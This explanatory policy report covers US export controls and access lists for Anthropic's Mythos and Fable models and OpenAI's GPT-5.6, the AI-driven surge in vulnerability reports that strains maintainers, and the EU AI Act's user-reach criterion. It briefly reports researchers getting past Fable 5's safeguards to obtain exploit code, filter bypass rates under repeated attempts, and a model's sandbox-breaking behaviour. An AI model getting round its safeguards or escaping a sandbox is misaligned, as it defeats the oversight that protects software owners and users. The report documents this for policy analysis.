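On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order was an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for all customers. On June 18 the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter from Congress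 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that also describes the action as a licence requirement.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness. In this argument, wide use is a reason to leave a model on the market, because a recall disrupts more people. But wide use also means that more people can try the method, and neither side published an estimate of how many would.

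The order's legal basis helps explain why the next step was a list. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on a statute about emerging technologies essential to national security and on a rule about diversion to foreign military-intelligence users. The rule depends on who receives an item and how they use it. The order was unusual because Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

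On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted. An export licence for physical goods normally states the quantity the exporter may ship, but neither Anthropic nor Axios reported any limit on how much the listed organisations could use Mythos 5.

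Anthropic described the recipients only as a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted from CNBC-TV18, cites an unnamed source for a figure of more than 100 companies and institutions. Bove's Fortune article, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), also gives a number above 100, which includes federal agencies. That is roughly half of the 200 organisations, many of them abroad, that Anthropic had announced at the start of the month.

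Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to the US organisations on the list. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that allied countries were still waiting for access and that Commerce could still withdraw it again.

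To settle the dispute, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and significant computing power for testing and research. None of these promises depends on how many people use a model. The 99% figure is a rate per attempt, so retries matter here too. If one independent attempt in a hundred got past the filter, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic maintains that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make even repeated successes harmless.

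### GPT-5.6 and a preview for about 20 partners

During the dispute with Anthropic, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

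OpenAI confirmed the request when it launched the limited preview on June 26. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, it said the preview was for a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. OpenAI did not say how many partners there were, but Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported 20 and said Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock was one way to access the model.

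It is less clear whether OpenAI or the government chose the organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder, which relied on The Information. OpenAI's public wording implies less government control, since a company can share a list of names without asking for consent. Officials still changed the release. In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The limited preview therefore counts as approval in practice, even if OpenAI picked every partner itself.

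The preview ended after 13 days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had examined the model further, and OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' source said the administration had given a "green light". A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." In *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, Holmberg (2026) also reported that the public launch was planned for July 9.

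Access widened from about 20 organisations to the general public in a single step. OpenAI used the preview partly to learn whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, and professional customers can help with that. But 20 organisations using the API and a coding tool are a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, who ask about homework, illnesses and many other things. To learn how the model would behave in heavy use, officials could have asked for an intermediate stage with a set number of users, but such a stage appears in none of the accounts.

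CNBC reported in July that the White House was choosing partners, which the White House denied, and tied the change to a new programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the change would affect both Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar group for its cybersecurity model. Quartz (2026) reported that companies would need Washington's consent before adding partners to any launch.

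No official document has confirmed this account. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a post from August, mentions Gold Eagle as an effort to coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities, which is different from choosing customers. In the same post, Anthropic says it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". The documents support a continuing government role in selecting Mythos users, but they don't show that officials had the final say over every launch.

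### What a list of organisations limits

A list fits the White House's security concern fairly well. Limiting release to a few known organisations reduces the number of unvetted people who can reach the model, which matters most for catastrophic misuse. The developer also knows whose accounts to monitor. The protection is incomplete, though, because the list doesn't limit how many people in each organisation can use the model. Lutnick's June 26 letter covered the foreign employees of every listed organisation, however many it had. In April, Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos.

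A list does much less to limit total use, since it doesn't restrict how many employees have accounts, how many requests they send, how many agents they run at once or how many tasks they give each one. Two organisations on the same list can therefore use the model in very different amounts. Suppose that an agent's search for flaws in one repository, a store of a program's code, takes 200 requests and 10 million tokens, 9 million of them input. At the prices for Mythos Preview, the search costs $350. Suppose also that a small water utility has two analysts who each start five such searches a week, while a large bank has a script that starts one a week for each of its 1,000 repositories.

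| Per week | One small utility | Fifty small utilities | One large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Agent jobs | 10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Requests | 2,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens | 100 million | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Cost | $3,500 | $175,000 | $350,000 |

The bank uses the model twice as much as all fifty utilities together. If each job lasts two hours and the bank runs all of them in one eight-hour night, it has 250 agents working at once. If officials refuse to admit 70 more utilities to save computing power, they prevent 700 jobs a week. But if the bank starts scanning its code every weekday, it adds 4,000 jobs a week without needing approval. Officials worried about capacity would do better to ask the bank how much it plans to use the model than to count the utilities.

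Published figures suggest that even a short list of organisations can use Mythos heavily, though the figures measure results and not tokens. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review 138 repositories in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* notes that 33 organisations reported the roughly 129,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic counted between April and July.

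Product design and lower prices can increase use further. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode, in which one agent hands parts of a job to several others, so a single customer can run many more agents without adding staff. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices for the newest version of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices the $350 job costs $112, so the bank could run three times as many jobs for the same money.

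A list can also leave out people who benefit from the model indirectly. A security company with 10,000 clients, for example, would be one name on it. In August, Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, and it began working with security companies to build the model into their tools. Customers receive a patch or an alert and cannot give Mythos instructions. Anthropic argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That is convincing for misuse, because a customer who can only receive patches has no obvious way to order an attack. But each scan still takes computing power, and someone has to deal with each finding.

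### Who can use these models in December 2026

In October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing list with applications. It merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security professionals and now offers three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the conditions. Defense Access is for teams that investigate attacks and check for flaws, though some individual researchers can qualify. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within days. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks and is open only to organisations, whose reviews may take weeks. Specialized Access is for a limited group that may test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applicants for this level with the US government, but existing Glasswing members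 moved into it without new approval for the models they already used.

The access levels differ mainly in which tasks the safeguards allow. Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model ten simulated hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. The published conditions cover identity, account security and the kind of work, but set no maximum number of requests or agents.

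Anthropic says vetted organisations have had access to Mythos 5.2 since November 9, through its cyber programme and a similar one for life scientists. Since November 30, verified security teams in the US public sector can also use it through Amazon's cloud for government customers. Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can use it through Claude Security. The public can use Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model, but its blocked requests about hacking or biology go to older models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). GPT-5.6 has had no partner list since its public launch in July, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models.

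## Vulnerability reports: the work that released models created for others

Security flaws are the best-measured case of AI models creating work for people other than their users. A model that never harms its own users can still find more flaws in other people's software than those people can repair. During 2026 several organisations published counts of flaws found, reported and repaired, so the workload can be compared with the capacity to handle it.

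### From a finding to an installed fix

A model produces a candidate, which is a suspected flaw in a program. Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. The maintainer (the person or team in charge of the program) writes and releases a fix, called a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the program has to install the new version, which large companies usually test first.

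Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of November 6, 2026 describes a flaw that went through all these steps. An Anthropic researcher reported a bug in how Linux, which many servers run, opens network connections. Anthropic's Claude model wrote a working attack that took full control of some servers. The Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October. On October 31, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute their own versions of Linux, still listed them as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that accept the type of connection involved, and saw scanning that seemed to be looking for the flaw.

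Finding flaws has become cheap. The same column reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux for flaws for ten days in October, at a cost of about $1.2 million. The run produced 2,300 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and turned 948 into working attacks, at roughly $1,279 each. Confirming a flaw can also be cheap when software does the checking. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected Linux flaw.

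The later steps still depend on people. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported in the spring that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Installing the patches takes even longer. The editorial cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. In May, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI had found.

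### The 2026 figures

Most publicly known flaws receive a number in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The list grew by 49,972 entries in 2025, according to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) describes FIRST's forecasts for 2026, which had a median of 59,000 new entries and an upper bound near 118,000. The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026), so a company that had hired staff for the median forecast would have been badly short of people.

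VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has stayed stable, so twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited ones. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google likewise found that exploitations had grown by almost 100%. The narrower list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA grew much less, from 245 confirmed cases in all of 2025 to 283 by the autumn of 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026).

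Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws on October 13 and credited language models for the volume (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In all of 2020, its previous record year, it fixed 1,261. Its monthly count was 163 in April, 208 in June, 621 in July and 1,415 in October (ID.nl, 2026, *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026*). Microsoft has engineers to write these patches, so the load falls mainly on its customers, who must test and install them. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

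Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often has only a few volunteers to do the same work. Anthropic scans such software with its own models and keeps a public ledger of the results. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
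| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the bottleneck. It has sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to confirm the flaws.

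VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the same ledger. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a further 4,866 were reported but not marked as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic's count of fixes is higher, at 629. VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair to maintainers, who have never seen most of those findings. They have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them by Anthropic's count, and 4% by VulnCheck's.

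### How the backlog grows

If r reports arrive each week and maintainers can handle c, with r larger than c, a backlog of B₀ reports grows to B₀ + (r − c) × t after t weeks. The formula does not include the model's failure rate, so even a model that refuses every dangerous request and never gives a false answer adds to the backlog if its users send reports faster than maintainers can handle them.

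On May 22, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

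At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear the remainder, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. The real queue is probably shorter, because maintainers can close a mistaken report without writing a patch, and they have had little time to handle the newest ones. However, Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it lowered its November totals after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings. If the May total also contained duplicates, reports have grown faster than the table shows.

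Each project has its own queue, so the average hides differences between projects. Suppose a team has 30 hours a week for security work. Checking a report takes one hour, and fixing a real flaw takes four more. If half the reports are correct, each takes three hours on average and the team can handle ten a week. When 15 arrive each week, the backlog grows by five a week, or 260 a year. Now suppose the model improves until every report is correct. Each report then takes five hours, so the team can handle only six a week. It fixes six flaws a week instead of five, but the backlog grows by nine. If each report also came with a good patch that cut the repair to one hour, the team could handle all 15.

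Sorting the queue by severity would help if the labels were reliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers therefore have to read most of the reports to find out which can wait.

Waiting has also become riskier, because other people with similar tools may find the same flaw. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen this happen several times and will release fixes more often, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of November 13. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. The change applies to reports sent from January 2027 and exempts findings that no human has reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic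 vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The invented team, handling ten reports a week in order of arrival, would start to miss a 30-day deadline once its backlog passed about 43 reports, which would take less than nine weeks at five extra reports a week.

### Maintainers and rushed patches

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data, and has published unusually detailed results. In January he ended the project's rewards for reported flaws because AI-written reports were swamping the team, Clubic reports. In May Mythos produced reports of five supposedly confirmed flaws in curl, but only one, of low severity, remained after hours of checking. By November the project had published 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still pending, according to VulnCheck. Outside firms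 confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a far higher share than in curl, though one well-tested program is a small sample.

Since October 26, curl has handled only serious flaws in private, and anyone who finds a less serious one must post it publicly. This saves the team work, but attackers can read about these flaws before a fix exists.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fared much better. Its engineers connected Mythos Preview and an older Claude model to their existing test system, and found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Mozilla employs people to repair Firefox and could choose how fast to scan, whereas curl had to deal with whatever strangers sent.

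Rushed patches can also cause failures. Microsoft's September update fixed about a thousand flaws and then needed an emergency patch for what it had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*. The evidence that patches caused November's outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA is weaker. International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, a security company that benefits from such worries, told analysts that side effects of patches and configuration changes were partly to blame. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a link between the outages, although the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching.

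### How much of the surge comes from released models

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck considers it undeniable that AI research accounts for most of the increase in recorded flaws. But VulnCheck could directly credit only 1,061 flaws to AI in the first half of the year, and Anthropic's 442 CVEs make up about 0.5% of the year's total. These are minimum figures, since nobody has to say which tool they used. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also lists causes unrelated to AI: old cases that the numbering bodies are only now recording, more advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the growing amount of software. Those causes can explain part of the rise in CVEs, but not the sevenfold increase in Microsoft's monthly fixes between June and October, which the company itself attributes to AI.

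The effects of released models are harder to separate from those of restricted ones. Glasswing partners found roughly 129,000 flaws between April and July, more than the number of entries added to the CVE list from January to mid-November. Many of these flaws must therefore never have received a CVE number, probably because the partners fixed them in their own software. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by the partners and by Anthropic's own scans were rated critical or high, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Microsoft's first jump came on July 14, only five days after GPT-5.6's public launch, which is too soon for the launch to explain it. Microsoft uses an internal system that combines several models.

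Curl's trouble with AI-written reports, however, began before Anthropic announced Mythos, so models that anyone could use must have produced them. Restricted and internal models seem to have found many of the serious flaws, while public models added many poor reports. No published data show how many reports came from each. For release reviews, this means that giving only 50 organisations access to a model can still create a very large amount of work for others, and that a developer can create that much work without releasing a model at all, as OpenAI did with its Linux run.

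### The case for finding flaws faster

Many of these flaws had existed for years and attackers could have found them first, so each repair leaves attackers one fewer to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who made the count and later criticised Anthropic's ledger, concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. Help Net Security's June article reports that only a small share of flaws needs urgent action. That month, CISA dropped fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines that can be reached from the internet.

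This is a good argument against slowing the search for flaws in general. But a reported flaw protects nobody until users install the patch, and some products no longer have anyone to write one. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller whose manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March. The first attempted attack came an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database. The Atlantic Council article predicts that efforts to find and report flaws will fail if they ignore a project's ability to respond. The Times Leader editorial calls for wider access for vetted defenders and public investment in open-source projects. In the formula, wider access raises r and investment raises c, so the order in which governments do them matters.

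### Whether reviewers considered the people who repair flaws

Anthropic did take repair time into account when it limited its April release, since it wanted to secure critical software before attackers had similar models. The partners could prepare their own systems, but the volunteers who maintain hundreds of open-source projects received reports they had not planned for. Less than three weeks before Fable 5's public release, maintainers had patched only about 6% of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.

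In the published accounts of the Mythos and GPT-5.6 reviews, officials considered hacking ability, safeguards and computing power, but not maintainers' time. The August framework is secret, so they may have discussed it privately. The clearinghouse created by the June order comes closest to addressing the problem, since better priorities would get dangerous flaws fixed sooner and joint scanning could prevent duplicate reports. But neither gives volunteer maintainers more time, and the order does not require anyone to consult the clearinghouse about when a model is released or how many organisations may use it.

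It is feasible to match planned scanning to repair capacity, because Anthropic already does it on a small scale. Before it sends a large batch of findings to one project, it agrees on a workable rate with the maintainers. The arrangement is voluntary and covers only Anthropic's own findings, so a customer who scans the same project with Claude can send as many reports as they like.

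## The European Union: the number of users as a criterion for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, unlike the American laws and bills, allows a model to be regulated more strictly because it is widely used. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, may consider the number of users when it decides whether a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", a status that brings extra duties. But the Act sets no threshold for the number of ordinary users, and the Commission does not appear to have given any model this status because of its use.

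A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Developers do not need a permit to release one in the EU, even if the model has systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission can restrict or recall the model after its release.

### Training compute and designation

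Every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report incidents. A model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on July 27, 2026.

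A model usually gets systemic-risk status by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model keeps the status unless the Commission accepts the argument.

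The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. To do so, it must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Growth in use can matter only through designation, because the compute threshold counts only the compute used for training.

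### Reach in the recitals and Annex XIII

The EU AI Act mentions reach in its recitals, which explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it but impose no duties. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) quotes Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Under Recital 111, a model should count as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the EU market "due to its reach". The "or" implies that a model of ordinary ability could qualify if enough people used it.

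The Act's definition of systemic risk supports a narrower reading. It describes a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and mentions reach only as one way for such a risk to affect the market. On that reading, a popular chatbot without such capabilities could not carry systemic risk. But the rule on designation refers to capabilities or an impact, and mentioning impact would have little purpose if designation always depended on capabilities alone. The broader reading therefore seems better, although a developer challenging a designation could argue for the narrower one in court.

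Annex XIII has two criteria for reach. The Commission must consider whether a model has a high impact on the EU market, and must presume this once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" established in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure. The other criteria in Recital 111 include the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Passing 10,000 business users is not enough by itself to give a model systemic-risk status, because it establishes only one criterion and the Commission must still make an overall assessment.

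Ten thousand is a low figure for a leading developer. OpenAI has two million business customers, so it would reach that figure if one in 200 were in the EU. The wording also covers businesses that can use the model, whether or not they do. A developer that offers 20 models through one API to 10,000 European companies has, on a literal reading, made all 20 available to each of them, including a model that hardly anyone chooses. The annex counts each firm as one business user, whatever its size.

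### What Röttger and colleagues propose to count

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the report by Röttger and colleagues in October 2025 as an external study, so its proposals are not Commission policy. Röttger and colleagues limit reach to people who interact directly with a model, such as someone who types a prompt into a chatbot or a developer who sends requests through an API. They exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an AI-written article or receiving an automated decision, because nearly every internet user encounters the output of the large models in some form, so counting it would not help distinguish one model from another.

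They are concerned about bias, meaning a tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. A model that usually argues against AI regulation when asked about it may sway a few users slightly, but with millions of users it could affect a public debate. They give similar examples for gender stereotypes in creative writing, American cultural norms and misleading answers about climate change. In each case a single conversation does little damage, and the model need not be especially capable.

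Röttger and colleagues consider these harms less severe but much more certain than those of frontier capabilities. They argue that reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". They support the second claim with examples and by noting that people already use the models very widely, but they do not measure how far any model has changed its users' opinions.

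A count of direct users includes a recruiter who uses a model to rank job applicants but omits the applicants, whom the model's bias affects. This omission matters less than it otherwise would because the Act covers recruitment separately, in its rules for high-risk systems. The count also omits people for whom users create work, such as the software maintainers who spent 2026 reading AI-written vulnerability reports.

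For each model, a company would report three figures a month:

- the registered users of its apps or websites who sent the model more than a set number of requests
- the unique internet addresses from which people without an account did the same
- the API users who did the same

The minimum number of requests should be above one, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. IP addresses are the least reliable of the three, because one person may use several and an office of 500 people may share one.

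Any company that makes a model available would have to report its users, even if another company developed the model. This would include cloud companies that resell closed models and start-ups that host open-weight models. The people who use an open-weight model through a host would therefore be counted. Nobody can count those who run a downloaded model on their own computers, but Röttger and colleagues expect them to be too few to matter when the relevant numbers are in the millions.

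They reject data that is easier to obtain. Downloads, search traffic and news coverage measure popularity, but they cannot show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. Surveys don't work either, because people know they use ChatGPT but seldom know which model version is answering. The Act regulates models, so the authority needs a user count for each model, and only the companies that serve the model have one.

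The authority would then add up all the companies' figures for each model every month and compare the total with a second threshold, above which the model's reach would count towards systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues don't set either threshold, because nobody outside the companies knows how many users each model has in the EU. They expect companies to start reporting at some thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of companies, and they suggest a systemic-risk threshold in the millions. The authority could collect reports for several months before imposing any duties based on them, and use the data to set the thresholds.

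### An example with 3.4 million users and 50,000 agents

Suppose a developer offers a model in its own app and through an API, and one API customer has built a popular language-learning app on the model. The figures are invented and cover one month in the EU.

| Use of the model | Company reporting | Users |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Developer | 3,000,000 |
| API customers | Developer | 2,000 |
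| Language-learning app | The customer that built it | 400,000 |
| Total | | 3,402,000 |

Without the customer's report, the authority would count 400,000 people as one API user. With the report, the model would exceed a trigger of three million users but not one of five million.

The total is approximate. If half of the language learners also use the developer's app, the total counts 200,000 people twice and is about 6% too high. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible, and it would matter only if the total were near the trigger. Small apps could cause a larger undercount. If 1,000 of the API customers each run an app with 900 users and the duty to report starts at 1,000 users, the total omits 900,000 people.

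Suppose a software company opens an API account and runs 50,000 agents. It counts as one user, so the total rises from 3,402,000 to 3,402,001. If each agent completes one coding job a day, at the 200 requests and 10 million tokens per job assumed earlier, the company sends 10 million requests and uses 500 billion tokens a day. That is about 17 times the 30 billion tokens used by the three million people with the developer's app, if each sends ten 1,000-token requests a day.

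Röttger and colleagues considered counting API calls but decided against it because a single user may make many calls. That makes sense for counting people whose views a model may influence, since 50,000 agents that repair software influence hardly anyone's views. But it is a poor reason to leave out calls when estimating errors, downstream load or misuse, which all depend on how much the model does. Agents can also shape opinion without adding to the user count. If the same company's agents wrote product reviews or political posts, millions of people could read them, but those readers would fall under indirect exposure.

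The law leaves the European Commission some room to take agents into account. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation under Annex XIII. But those criteria describe what a model can do, so a model that can run for hours on its own meets them whether ten agents are running or ten million.

### What developers tell the AI Office about expected use

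Once a model is classified as a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can learn about its use from the developer. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out a way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the final Code, commits signatories to giving the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they release a model. In it, they must describe how they expect people to use the model and explain their assumptions and uncertainties about its use and its integration into other products. They must also justify their view that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

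A developer could include user numbers in all three places. It could write, for example, that it expects 20 million users in the first year and that its case for the model's safety holds up to 50 million. But none of the provisions requires a figure, and a developer could describe expected use as "consumer chat and business software" without indicating the volume. Outsiders cannot check whether developers give figures, because the full reports go only to the AI Office and the public sees summaries at most.

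The chapter goes further than the American measures in dealing with changes after release. A signatory must update its report, and redo the full risk assessment behind it, if it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The listed grounds include a material change in the model's use or its integration into other products. Moving an unchanged model from business customers to a free app could therefore require a new assessment, which the American AI Security Act would not demand. But the signatory judges whether the change undermines its justification, and if the model itself has not changed, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. It could therefore complete the assessment after most of the new users had arrived.

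Signatories also send an updated report at least every six months for each of their most capable models, unless its capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" have not changed. Affordances are features of a model's setting, such as its access to tools. The third draft of the Code, the latest version when Röttger and colleagues wrote, counted the number of business users and end-users as an affordance. On that definition, growth in users alone would require the six-monthly report.

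Other provisions take account of how much a model will be used without requiring anyone to measure it. Signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose, which may depend on how many people have access or how much computing power the model uses in operation. Once a year, they review their whole safety framework against the use they expect over the next 12 months. The Code also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, in which a developer starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring results come in. This resembles the limited releases of Mythos and GPT-5.6, except that the developer decides how quickly to widen access.

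The decision to proceed still depends mainly on capability. Signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must separately estimate the probability of each harm. That probability should rise with use for any harm that can occur in an ordinary conversation, but the estimate can be just a label such as "moderate".

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It still prefers informal talks with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

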